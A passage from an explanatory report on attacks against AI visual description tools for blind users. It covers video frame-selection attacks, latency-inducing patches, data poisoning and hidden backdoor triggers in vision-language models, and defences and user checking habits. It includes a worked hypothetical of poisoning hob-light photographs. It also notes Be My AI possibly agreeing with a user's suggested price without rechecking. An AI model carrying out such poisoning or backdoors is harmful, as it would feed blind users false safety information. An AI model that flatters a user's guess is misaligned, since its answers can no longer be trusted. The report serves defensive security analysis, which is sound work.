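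The researchers tested three selection methods with six open models and six types of harmful content, again using four-second clips. The table shows how often the models failed to recognise the event, averaged over all models and types:

| Selection method | Basis for choosing frames | Unaltered clip | Clip altered by PoisonVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKS | Relevance, avoiding similar frames | 42.2% | 90.5% |
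| AKS | Relevance, with coverage of the whole video | 30.2% | 88.8% |
| FRAG | Relevance alone | 16.7% | 90.5% |

The perturbation raises failure rates by between 48 and 74 percentage points. The attack seems to work by keeping frames out of the selection, not by making them unrecognisable. In 48 pairs of videos, AKS kept an average of 1.69 of the clip's four frames without the perturbation and 0.71 with it. Uniform sampling, which ignores relevance, kept 0.92 in both cases.

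That last figure also helps explain the earlier omission results. With uniform sampling, the models received nearly one harmful frame per video on average, yet they failed to recognise the event in 93–99% of videos. With FRAG and unaltered clips, they received at least 3.5 of the four frames on average and failed in only 16.7%. One frame is about 3% of the 32 the model receives, and four are 12.5%. Sparse sampling may therefore cause many of these failures by leaving too little evidence of an event, even when it doesn't miss the event completely. This is an inference from the averages, since the researchers didn't vary the number of harmful frames on its own.

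The attack worked at least as well when the user asked the model to detect the harm, describe it and then check again as it did with a single question. The models sometimes reported harm but named the wrong event, such as a theft instead of a shooting.

The best of seven defences tested on one model was to combine relevance scores from several scoring models, which reduced the attack's average success rate from 93.2% to 77.5%. In a separate test with AKS, shrinking the video to 360 lines cut the rate from 94% to 46%, but as with still pictures, this could also make small print harder to read. Cao and colleagues also suggest auditing a random sample of the discarded frames, which could reveal that the system has skipped something important.

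PoisonVID is designed to attack automated moderation of uploaded videos. The same method could threaten a tool that describes downloaded videos if the tool selects frames by relevance, but there seems to be no public information on whether any assistive product does this. The attacker must also control the video file, so the result doesn't apply directly to a live camera.

### Forcing a slow answer

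An attacker can also slow a tool down without making its answer false. A language model writes one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small patch that makes a video model keep writing when "yes" or "no" would be enough. The same patch works on videos the attacker has never seen, but the attacker needs white-box access to compute it.

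On driving videos, the open model Qwen3-VL-4B normally answered in 2 tokens and 0.16 seconds. With the patch in every frame, it wrote 395 tokens on average and took 15.57 seconds. Video-LLaVA's response time rose from 0.38 to 11.47 seconds, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's from 1.12 to 9.38 seconds. In the abstract, the delay is described as more than 15 times the normal time, but Qwen3-VL-4B took about 15 seconds longer, or nearly 100 times its normal time.

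Smaller patches caused shorter delays. In separate tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, a patch 48 pixels wide added 3.8 seconds, and one 224 pixels wide added 11.9 seconds. Sampling fewer frames lengthened the delay. A patch that added 6.7 seconds with 16 frames added 14.7 seconds with 8, so a developer who lowers the frame rate to save time could make this attack more effective.

Delays build up if a tool finishes each request before starting the next. Tang and colleagues express this as:

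Tₙ = t + max(0, Tₙ₋₁ − Δ)

Here t is the time needed for one answer, Δ is the time between requests, and Tₙ is the total delay of answer n. If a tool sends a request every 3 seconds and each answer takes 15 seconds, the first answer is 15 seconds late. The second request waits 12 seconds before the model starts on it, so its answer is 27 seconds late, and the third answer is 39 seconds late. A user walking at one metre per second hears the third answer 39 metres past the place it describes.

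The experiment inserted the patch digitally and did not test printed patches or walking. Placing the patch at a random position instead of a fixed corner cut the added delay from 6.7 to 4.2 seconds. A patch computed on one set of driving videos worked well on another set, but the answers it produced on general videos were much shorter. An attacker targeting pedestrians would probably need to compute a new patch and make it work from changing distances and angles. Faint noise spread over the patch area had no useful effect, so a sighted passer-by might well notice a physical patch.

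Limiting the length of answers should help. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote about 25 tokens per second under attack, so a 50-token limit would stop it after roughly two seconds. The user might then hear a useless answer, but the next request could start on time. A live tool could also discard requests that are too old. Tang and colleagues didn't test either measure, and finding the shortest limit that still leaves room for a useful warning would require tests with blind users.

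### Why a late warning can be as harmful as a false one

Suppose a camera captures a step 3 metres ahead of someone walking at 1 metre per second. A warning that starts 2.4 seconds later leaves the user 0.6 seconds to hear it and stop. If the delay is 5 seconds, the user has already reached the step, and the warning is no more useful than no warning, even though the tool described the picture correctly.

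A late description can also mislead the user about where things are. "The path ahead is clear" may describe the corridor the user has just left, when there are now stairs ahead. "Obstacle on your left" becomes wrong if the user has turned around. A user who hears nothing may assume that the tool has found no danger.

The 2.4-second delay is realistic for some tools even without an attacker. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *I Can See Forever!*, measured average response delays of 2.26 to 2.66 seconds in three real-time video systems. A test that checks only whether the words match the image will miss failures caused by delay, so it also has to record when the camera captured the scene, when the user heard the answer and how far the user moved in between.

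### How well video tools work without an attacker

Zhang and colleagues' study gives the most direct baseline for these tools in assistive tasks. Their VisAssistDaily test covers nine kinds of task, including climbing stairs, finding a cane, reading a book and boarding a vehicle. Three people wearing blindfolds carried out the tasks with each system:

| System | Tasks completed in English | Tasks completed in Chinese |
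|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| Zhipu | 55.2% | 73.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 53.3% | 61.2% |

GPT-4o had a high average success rate but completed only 50% of transport tasks in English. In the most worrying error among the paper's examples, a user at the bottom of a staircase asked what was ahead, and Zhipu replied that the user had reached the top and described a flat hallway.

The researchers then asked eight people to use Zhipu on their own phones: five who were blind or severely visually impaired, and three sighted people wearing blindfolds. On the set tasks, the visually impaired participants had an average success rate of 79%, while the blindfolded ones succeeded every time. On tasks they chose themselves, the averages were 75% and 93%. The groups are tiny and differ in age, but the results suggest that tests with blindfolded people may overstate how well a tool works for its real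 users. Participants rated their satisfaction with the system from 6 to 9 out of 10. One said it could recognise stairs but often didn't explain what to do next.

Video assistants normally wait for a question, so they can't warn about a hazard the user doesn't know to ask about. Zhang and colleagues collected SafeVid, a set of 1,204 video clips labelled with four levels of risk. They trained VITA-1.5 on it and had the software query the model at regular intervals. The model's accuracy at recognising hazards rose from 26% to 62.24%.

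Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those errors were missed hazards or false alarms. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) reports that one model was 95% accurate on stairs even though it nearly always answered that there were none. This can happen because most pictures contain no stairs. If stairs appear in 5 of 100 pictures, a model that never reports them is right 95 times but misses every staircase. The paper's model also found only 17% of construction zones and 24% of surface hazards.

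Zhang and colleagues tested security only with a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. The jailbreak succeeded on Zhipu, but the test doesn't show whether an attacker could make the system miss a staircase.

### Whether systems from 2026 do better

Newer systems have improved in some respects, but unprompted warnings remain difficult. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 761 videos. Visually impaired people recorded 530 of them, which made up about 94% of the footage. To score well on warnings, a model had to say something correct at the right time. GPT-5 did best with 21.9 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 21.3. GPT-5 scored 62.9 when it only had to answer users' questions.

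Models designed for continuous video did worst on warnings, scoring 0.2 to 3.1. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to training on video captions and narration, which contain few examples of the guidance a blind person needs. The test doesn't include the newest models or Guided Vision, so it can't show how well current products give warnings.

VIABench also tests whether a model warns the user that something is blocking the camera. GPT-5 scored 25.7 on this and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1. This matters for security because covering a lens is much easier than computing a perturbation, and a blind user may not notice that the camera is blocked.

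ForeSightGuide combines a VLM with separate software that detects objects and predicts their movement. In 107 decisions, it missed 12 important obstacles, compared with 42 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6 for GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 gave 186 unnecessary alerts, while ForeSightGuide gave 32. Too many alerts can distract a user from the one that matters, so the system that misses the fewest obstacles isn't necessarily the safest.

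In a walking test of ForeSightGuide, Wang and colleagues found that 71.3% of the fast checks and 84.4% of the VLM's instructions were correct. These figures aren't comparable with the 62.24% from SafeVid, because ForeSightGuide had to suggest a safe action, while the SafeVid model had to identify a level of risk. ChatGPT graded the walking test, so its errors could have affected the result.

An attacker could also target the way ForeSightGuide avoids unnecessary alerts. Before the VLM receives an image, the software masks objects that it considers harmless, such as a bicycle moving away. If an attacker could make the software misjudge a real obstacle as harmless, it would hide that obstacle from the VLM. Wang and colleagues didn't test this attack, but like PoisonVID, it would remove evidence before the model that writes the description could use it.

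## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning happens before a model is used, whereas planted text, perturbations and video attacks change its input during use. An attacker corrupts part of the training data, and the finished model then gives false answers about unaltered pictures. Taking a second photograph may not help, because the fault is in the model.

### Shifted concepts and silent backdoors

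Poisoning can change how a model interprets a whole concept. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early poisoning attack on VLMs, made a model mistake a car's "check engine" light for its "low fuel" light in new, ordinary photographs.

A backdoor stays silent until its trigger appears. *Phantasia* (2026) gives a compact definition, which in the notation used so far is:

f(q, x) = y, but f(q, G(x, τ)) = y*

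Here τ is the trigger, G(x, τ) is the picture x with the trigger added, y is the correct answer and y* is the attacker's false answer. The trigger might be a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole picture or an ordinary object. The attacker controls who hears the false answer by choosing where the trigger appears.

Poisoned training data can shift a model's concept of an object, such as an engine light, or plant a backdoor that a hidden trigger activates. Someone who has the finished model can also add a backdoor by retraining it. A tester who photographs enough engine lights will discover a shifted concept, but may never discover a backdoor this way without knowing the trigger.

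### From a corrupted photograph to a false answer

Suppose a small developer adapts an open VLM for use in kitchens by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on 3,500 captioned photographs of appliances from a public collection. A rival who wants the tool to fail contributes 50 photographs of the child-lock light on a hob. Each caption correctly explains that the light shows the child lock is on, so a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

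The rival has also added a faint perturbation to each photograph. A person still sees a child-lock light, but the vision encoder turns the photograph into numbers like those it produces for the residual-heat light, which warns that the hob is still hot. During fine-tuning, the model learns to connect those numbers with the words "child lock".

Months later, a blind user points a phone at a hot hob and asks what the light means. The encoder produces its usual output for a heat light, but the language model has learned to associate that output with a child lock, so the user hears that the lock is on.

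The example is invented, but the method and the quantities come from Xu and colleagues, who added poisoned pairs to 3,500 clean ones and trained the open model LLaVA-1.5 on them. With 30 poisoned pairs, the model gave the attacker's answer in over 60% of tests. With 50, or about 1.4% of the data, it did so in over 80% of tests on the engine light and over 95% of tests that swapped one politician for another. Pixel values changed by at most 8 levels out of 255. When the pixel changes were computed on a different VLM, the attack was less effective but usually still worked. It also worked after image compression in three of four tasks.

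Xu and colleagues also trained models to describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. The video game result is weaker evidence because the clean model already described the games that way for about half the test pictures.

To plant a backdoor instead, the rival could submit photographs of heat lights with a particular sticker in view, captioned as child-lock lights. The model would then identify heat lights correctly except when the sticker appeared. A careful reviewer could catch these captions because they don't match the pictures.

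### Where corrupted data or weights can enter

The plausibility judgements in this table are inferences from the access each route requires.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Plausibility for a visual description tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web-scale pretraining data | Published pictures and captions that a data collector might copy | Easy to attempt, hard to aim at one product |
| Fine-tuning sets | Dozens or hundreds of accepted image-caption pairs | Plausible if the set is small and open to contributors |
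| Users' photographs and corrections | One or more accounts, and a product that trains on submissions | Depends on the product's data policy |
| Downloaded model weights | A model to retrain, and a developer who installs the result | Plausible for small developers |
| The outside model behind an app | Inside access at the supplier, or success through its training data | Unlikely for an outsider, but hard for the app maker to detect |

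An attacker may need to poison very little of a web-scale dataset. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) cites an earlier attack on models like CLIP that succeeded with 3 poisoned samples among 3 million. But an attacker who publishes poisoned images can't know which developer will collect them, or whether later training will weaken their effect. An attack that does reach a widely used vision encoder can spread, because a compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to every task built on it, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

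Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so each poisoned pair has more influence on the model. Developers also tend to check them more carefully, which is why Xu and colleagues made the captions in their poisoned pairs match the pictures. Developers of assistive technology may be more vulnerable than most because photographs of specialised equipment are scarce, so a few contributors could supply most of the examples of one device.

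Users' corrections would be more useful to an attacker than their photographs, because a correction supplies the words the model learns. Be My Eyes' privacy policy rules out poisoning Be My AI this way. None of the studies in this area tested poisoning through an assistive app's users.

Downloaded weights give an attacker more control. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone can add a backdoor to a finished model without its original training data. The method, VLOOD, used 3,000 public image-text pairs and 3,000 altered copies with a small pixel pattern as the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the attacker's phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions for pictures with the trigger, but also in 62.7% of captions for pictures without it, which a tester would notice. VLOOD kept the first figure at 99.9% and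 reduced the second to zero, partly by keeping the model's answers on clean pictures close to those of the original model.

VLOOD inserted a fixed phrase into captions that were otherwise meant to stay accurate, so it doesn't show that a model will misidentify an object. It does show that a normal caption on a normal picture is weak evidence of where the model's weights came from. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a poisoned LLaVA model took only about 20 minutes. The attacker would still have to persuade a developer to install the model, for example by offering it as a free version adapted to assistive use.

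An app built on another company's model, such as Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's, inherits whatever that model has learned. The app maker can't inspect the weights or the training data, and the supplier may replace the model without any change to the app.

None of these studies reports a poisoned assistive product. Their experiments used general models.

### What BackdoorVLM tested

The broadest comparison of these attacks is *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark published in November 2025 by researchers in China, Singapore and Australia. It defines five attack goals:

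- Targeted refusal makes the model decline to answer.
- Malicious injection adds the attacker's text to the end of a normal answer.
- A jailbreak makes the model follow harmful requests.
- Concept substitution replaces one thing with another in an otherwise normal answer. In the tests, a car became a banana.
- Perceptual hijacking makes the model respond as if it had received a different picture. In the tests, this was the Mona Lisa.

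Of the benchmark's five goals, concept substitution and perceptual hijacking are the closest to a false description. Concept substitution would produce an answer like the one about the hob if the replacement were more believable than a banana. Perceptual hijacking could make the model describe every jar as the same jar. Malicious injection could also mislead a blind user if the added text made a false claim. None of the goals is an omission, so the benchmark doesn't measure how easily a trigger could make a model leave out a staircase or an allergy warning.

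The researchers compared 12 attack methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three methods put the trigger in the typed question, five in the image and four in both. They added about 200 poisoned examples to a clean training set of 20,000 for a poisoning rate of roughly 1%, or 1,000 for roughly 5%. In the main tests, they trained the language model and the projector but left the vision encoder unchanged.

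The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA for three of the triggers. The small patch was a square of random noise, and the overlay was a faint cartoon covering the whole image.

| Goal | Typed word, 1% poisoned | Small patch, 1% | Small patch, 5% | Overlay, 1% | Overlay, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Malicious injection | 100% | 0% | 98.3% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
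| Jailbreak | 99.7% | 32.3% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0% | 17.1% | 71.7% | 70.2% | 77.8% |
| Perceptual hijacking | 98.4% | 0.6% | 65.4% | 93.8% | 98.1% |

With 1% of the training data poisoned, the small patch hardly worked. Even its 17.1% success rate for concept substitution overstates the effect, because the same model made the substitution in 11.2% of cases without the trigger. At 5%, the patch was effective for every goal. The overlay worked less well on Qwen at 1%, with success rates of 36.3% for concept substitution and 72.2% for perceptual hijacking.

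Typed triggers were the most reliable, and when the researchers trained a model with both a typed and a visual trigger, the visual one usually had almost no effect on its own. Typed triggers are less of a threat to blind users than their high success rates suggest, because a stranger or seller can put an object in front of the camera but can't normally choose the words of the user's question. A supplier could still put a trigger word in the app's fixed instructions. An attacker could also choose a word that users often say, but the trigger would then fire for many people and be easier to discover.

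An image might activate a backdoor that responds to typed text. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to alter a picture so that its internal representation resembles that of a typed trigger. The question itself doesn't contain the trigger. The attacker doesn't retrain the model, but does need the original trigger and the weights of a model that already has a backdoor. Because the method perturbs the image file, it would suit a picture sent to the user better than a sticker in the street.

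Shadowcast scored 0% on both models in BackdoorVLM's concept substitution test. BackdoorVLM attributes this to the choice of a car and a banana, since Xu and colleagues designed the attack for pairs of similar concepts. This limit does little to protect blind users, because a confusion between two similar warning lights is more believable than one between a car and a banana, and so more likely to go undetected.

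### Ordinary objects as triggers

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary objects as triggers instead of stickers or overlays, which a filter could detect in the picture. A small classifier scores how strongly each training picture shows the chosen object, such as a surfboard or a dog. If the score passes a threshold, the attacker inserts a false phrase into the caption and leaves the picture unchanged. The trained model then adds the phrase whenever the object is clearly in view.

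In another attack, Shen and colleagues changed how the model internally handled features associated with cats, without including any pictures of cats in the training data. The finished model misidentified cats as dogs or other animals. Removing suspicious cat pictures from the data couldn't have prevented this. But the error affects cats in general, so a tester who tries a few cat photographs should find it, as with a shifted concept.

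Both attacks require control of the training process as well as the data, so the attacker is more likely to be a dishonest supplier than a member of the public. Shen and colleagues report high success rates on BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a moderate drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

An attacker could also target blind users by choosing an ordinary object as the trigger. White canes and guide-dog harnesses probably appear far more often in blind people's pictures than in those a sighted developer uses for testing, so a backdoor triggered by one of them could pass the developer's tests and then affect blind users. This is an inference, and Shen and colleagues didn't test assistive equipment.

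*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu's doctoral thesis (August 2025), covers VLOOD and a related attack called TrojVLM. Lyu also worked on VLOOD and the concept-guided attacks, so the thesis doesn't independently confirm those results. In language models with a backdoor, the trigger word draws the model's attention away from the words that carry the meaning, and the thesis's most useful addition is a detector that looks for this shift. BackdoorVLM shows something similar in two example images, where attention gathered on the patch. With the overlay, attention spread out, so a detector that looks for attention concentrated in one place might miss that kind of trigger.

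### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the hob sticker appears in one of every 5,000 photographs and always causes a false answer, while the tool answers 95% of other questions correctly. Its overall accuracy is:

A = (4,999/5,000 × 95%) + (1/5,000 × 0%) = 94.98%

If a hidden trigger appears in 0.02% of photographs, it lowers a model's average accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, which developers are unlikely to investigate. Most tests of 1,000 random photographs wouldn't reveal the trigger's effect at all. The chance that N random photographs include no trigger is (1 − p)^N, where p is the trigger's frequency, so for 1,000 photographs it is 0.9998^1,000, or about 82%.

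A developer would need to test about 15,000 random photographs for a 95% chance of including the sticker at least once. The test would produce about 750 ordinary errors and, on average, three caused by the backdoor. If the attacker invented the trigger pattern, it may never appear in a random sample, however large.

In BackdoorVLM, LLaVA's score on ordinary visual questions fell from 76.7 to between 75.1 and 75.3 after fine-tuning on data poisoned at a rate of 1%, and Qwen's fell from 83.1 to between 81.5 and 81.9. These small drops may have little to do with the backdoors, because the benchmark compares the poisoned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on clean data alone.

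An average score can also hide a shifted concept. Xu and colleagues tested their poisoned models on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, and the scores were close to the clean model's. Even a test with real assistive photographs will miss a misread warning light if it contains few or no pictures of that light. Testing each safety-critical object separately would catch the shift, but a backdoor can be detected only if the test includes its trigger.

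### Filtering the training data

People who review a training set can spot captions that plainly don't match their pictures, but they would miss Shadowcast's pairs, which match. Automatic filters look for samples with unusual internal representations, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Such a filter might catch Shadowcast if it used the same encoder as the attacker, because the picture would resemble one concept to that encoder while the caption described another. Xu and colleagues didn't test this or any other defence.

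Ishmam and Thomas point out that an imperfect filter may leave enough poisoned data for an attack to work. If an attacker publishes 300 corrupted pairs and a filter removes 99% of them, three remain, the number that succeeded in the experiment they cite. Strict filters could also remove harmless photographs taken by blind people, because blur and odd framing make them unusual.

### Searching for triggers and repairing the model

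A developer who has a model's weights can search for the trigger. The survey describes Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a pattern that pushes many inputs towards the same answer and then repairs the model. This suits a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but a VLM can produce an almost unlimited range of sentences, so the search has no obvious list of answers to test. A natural object such as a dog also may not look like a trigger, even if the search finds it.

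STRIP, which also appears in the survey, checks inputs while the model is running. It alters each input heavily and tests whether the answer stays the same, because a normal answer should change but a trigger may keep forcing the attacker's answer. This test should work better against perceptual hijacking, where the model treats every picture as the same one, than against concept substitution, where the rest of the answer still depends on the scene. Fine-Pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model, which can weaken a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

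Newer defences are designed for VLMs directly. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a method that changes blocks of the training images and adjusts how the model learns from the different versions. The paper reports that this suppresses backdoors at low to moderate poisoning rates while preserving normal answers, so the method may still fail on heavily poisoned data. BackdoorVLM did not test any defences.

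### Semantic Shield

Ishmam and Thomas's defence, Semantic Shield, works while an encoder is learning to match images and captions. A language model lists features that the picture should contain based on its caption, which for a dog might be paws and fur. Training then encourages the encoder to focus on parts of the image that match these features, and gives less weight to image-caption pairs that match poorly overall. A patch in the corner doesn't look like fur or a paw, so the encoder is less likely to connect it with the attacker's caption.

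Semantic Shield worked very well on models like CLIP. On the COCO image collection, pictures with a patch trigger retrieved the attacker's caption first in 90.7% of tests without the defence and 0.9% with it. For two kinds of nearly invisible trigger, the defence cut the rate from 100% to zero. It also worked against poisoning without a trigger. In a test of poisoning meant to make the model connect dogs with captions about boats, it cut the share of dog pictures with a boat caption among the first ten results from 82% to 2.5%.

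With the protection, the model found a correct caption within its first ten results less often, with the rate falling from 68.1% to 62.1% in the worst case. Ishmam and Thomas also warn that the method may work less well on charts and abstract text, which lack clear visual features to list. This possible weakness matters because reading print is the most common use of visual description tools. They add that the method doesn't rule out attacks through the captions. An ordinary object used as a trigger might also get past the protection, since it can match a feature that the caption leads the encoder to expect, although Ishmam and Thomas didn't test this.

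### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each picture, caption and model file came from and who has changed it since. For model files, the record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A developer can compare this code with the one the original publisher lists to detect a swapped or modified download. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the record to find everything that person supplied, remove it and retrain the model.

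A provenance record doesn't show whether the original material was trustworthy. The rival's hob photographs would have an accurate entry, with the right name, date and source, and a backdoored model would match its hash if the publisher had planted the backdoor. None of these studies measures how much provenance records reduce poisoning. The records are only as complete as the supplier makes them, and an app maker that depends on a closed model has to ask the supplier for them.

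## How blind users check a description, and when checking fails

Most attacks on a visual description tool do harm only if the user believes the false description. Regular users know that these tools make mistakes and have found many ways to catch them without sight. But they learned these methods from ordinary errors, not from errors designed to pass a check.

### Touch, sound, context and other people

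For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States who used visual assistance apps at least weekly. The interviews took place in late 2023, when all 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so many of the examples involve older software that reads print or names objects.

Some checking is so routine that people hardly notice doing it. One participant automatically corrects "dot corn" to "dot com" when an app misreads a web address. Another can tell canned beans from canned tomatoes by shaking the can. When an app suggested that a package contained ice pops or an ice cream bar, a third participant felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. Knowing a place also helps. Someone who used Be My AI in a familiar bar noticed that it listed tequila brands the bar didn't sell. *More Than Just Access* (2026), a more recent interview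 study, also found that people check descriptions most easily when they already know something about the subject.

One participant checked Be My AI's answer with a phone call rather than a camera. The participant wanted to give family the extension number of a work phone for emergencies, and Be My AI had read the number out. The participant rang it before passing it on and reached the school counsellor.

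Participants also checked descriptions with sighted people, sometimes in passing. The same participant doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in the staff room and asked a colleague, who confirmed there was one. For anything important, people planned ahead and asked a trusted friend or relative.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among users of newer tools, based on interviews with only six people. One participant scans the barcode first, then listens to check that the AI's description matches. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. That participant always double-checks medicine but doesn't mind whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi.

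### Facts that leave no trace

Blind users can't use sound or touch to check a can's expiry date, its price or whether the food contains nuts. The same is true of colours, text on a screen, a stain on a shirt, a sign across the road or a picture in a message. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants avoided using AI for tasks like finding stains because they couldn't easily check the answer.

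Users can still rule out an absurd answer from context. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao et al., 2026), a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, describes a participant who asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024". She knew the salad couldn't be that old, but she would have had no reason to doubt a false date a week away. A few participants in the study accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which are hard to check by other means.

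One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study needed to complete a work document that gave a deadline as "10/01", meaning 10 January. Seeing AI presented it as 1 October, a believable mistake because both dates are plausible deadlines. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would choose this kind of error, giving a plausible but wrong value for something the user can't check by touch.

### How many errors people find

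*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how well 12 blind and low-vision people caught errors. In their own homes, participants received a phone with a recognition app and 15 grocery items, several of which were hard to tell apart by touch, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants first heard a list of all 15 items. They then photographed each one, listened to the name the app gave it, and reported whether they thought the name was right and how certain they were. Afterwards, they repeated the task with the items in a different order.

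The app, which the researchers had built for the experiment, was right about 76% of the time. The table shows the average number of trials per participant:

| | Participant thought the app was right | Participant thought the app was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| App was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| App was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

On average, participants found 49% of the app's errors. Their checks still lowered the error rate, from about 24% of all trials to about 14% of the names they accepted (3.67 of 25.5). They rarely rejected a correct answer.

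The participants didn't find more errors when they repeated the task. They found 51% the first time and 46% the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, although they decided faster the second time (4.2 seconds instead of 6.8). When they accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases, so their confidence gave them little protection against errors. Eight of the 12 said that spotting errors wasn't difficult.

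One participant noticed the app's mistake only after picking up a second can of flavoured water, which the app also called apricot. Someone with a single can at home wouldn't have had that clue.

The one-half figure shouldn't be applied directly to Be My AI or Guided Vision. The app in the study was a simple object recogniser that could name only the 15 items, and participants varied widely in how many errors they found. They knew the possible items and were told to look for errors, which probably made the task easier than everyday use, but the lookalike items made it harder. Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test with planted errors.

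In interviews before the task, participants described how they used their regular apps. For nine of 20 combinations of participant and app, they said they never checked the output, sometimes because they trusted it and sometimes because they thought errors were obvious. For six, they said they never encountered errors. Hong and Kacorri point out that people may not have noticed them, a problem that also affects the accuracy ratings in the AFB survey.

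### The time it takes to check by ear

Checking a description can require a lot of listening. In a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, 11 blind participants practised with Be My AI in a lab and then used it in their daily lives for 10 days. The researchers collected 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from daily life. In a typical everyday interaction, the participant entered 10 words and the app replied with 160. Some conversations ran to 21 turns.

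When a participant asked no follow-up question, the app's reply averaged 85 words, which takes about 25 seconds to hear at an assumed speech rate of 200 words per minute. Listening to descriptions of four photographs of one can would take about 100 seconds, and doing the same for ten cans would take about 17 minutes, not counting the time to take the pictures. Many screen reader users listen faster, but they still have to remember the first description while they hear the second.

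Part of the delay came from the app's design. Be My AI described the whole photograph before the user could ask a question, and six of the 11 participants found this a serious limitation. Co-author Yuehan Qiao warns that having to find the relevant detail can delay action and create safety concerns (quoted in the university's own account of the study, Robinson, 2026).

Participants weren't in a hurry in 85% of the everyday interactions with the app. They were alone in 67%, so there was often nobody nearby to ask. The results are weaker evidence about someone deciding which way to walk on a busy street. In the VisionPal study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that people were less likely to start a conversation with the app in public, partly because they didn't want others to hear their questions. Follow-up questions may therefore be least convenient in the places where a stranger could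 put up a misleading sign.

### Testing each check against an attacker

The table applies the users' checks to the attacks described so far. The entries are inferences from how the attacks work, because none of these user studies included an attacker.

| Check | False text in the camera's view | Altered image file | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | Works if the claim is about something the user can feel, hear or smell | Rarely possible without the real object | Works if the claim is about something the user can feel, hear or smell |
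| Context | Catches only implausible claims | Catches only implausible claims | Catches only implausible claims |
| New photograph | Often fails if the text is still in view | Works if the user has the real object to photograph | Often fails if the same object or trigger is in view |
| Barcode | Identifies the product, unless the attacker also controls the barcode | Needs the real object, or a genuine barcode in the picture | Works if the barcode reader doesn't use the poisoned model |
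| Second tool | Depends on whether that model also believes the text | Depends on whether the attack transfers | Works if the second model doesn't share the fault |
| Trusted sighted person | Usually works | Usually works | Works |

Taking another photograph often does little against a planted sign. In the tests with photographs from smart glasses, planted text made Gemini 2.5 Flash give false assurance about stairs 88% of the time. If each of three photographs independently had that chance of a false answer, all three answers would be false 68% of the time. Moving closer for a clearer picture may make a false answer more likely, because planted text worked better at short range.

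A barcode can identify the brand of sauce in a jar even if a sticker on the front is misleading, but it doesn't normally give the jar's price or expiry date. A dishonest seller could also cover the barcode with one from another product, although the shop's till might then expose the switch.

Some users ask the tool whether it is sure. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees described questioning an AI about a red shirt and being told that it was actually maroon. In the Maryland study, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The participant asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app then gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues warn that the model may have agreed with the user without rechecking the image. It would be safer to ask for the price again without suggesting a number, preferably with a new photograph.

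A model can also be wrong when it repeats its answer. Be My AI called one user's white cane a hiking pole and repeated the mistake when the user asked directly whether it was a white cane.

Users often blame themselves when an answer seems wrong. Sakib and colleagues' participants tended to suspect their lighting or camera position before the model. This is often reasonable, given how much blur and framing affect accuracy, but it would help an attacker, because a user who blames the photograph has no reason to report a suspicious sign or to stop trusting the tool near it.

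### When two tools agree

Agreement between two tools is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a user asks two tools whether a packet contains nuts, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. So when they agree, they are wrong in 1 of 82 cases, or about 1.2%, compared with 10% for one tool alone.

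Now suppose 100 of 10,000 packets carry an attack that always fools the first tool and fools the second 60% of the time. The error rates on the other packets stay the same.

| Packets | First tool gives a false answer | Second tool gives the same false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 without an attack | 990 | 99 |
| 100 with an attack | 100 | 60 |

The second tool exposes 90% of the first tool's ordinary errors but only 40% of the planted ones. So planted answers make up about 9% of the first tool's false answers, but 38% of the false answers on which both tools agree. In the 60 cases where both tools give the planted answer, a sensible check leaves the user more confident in a false answer.

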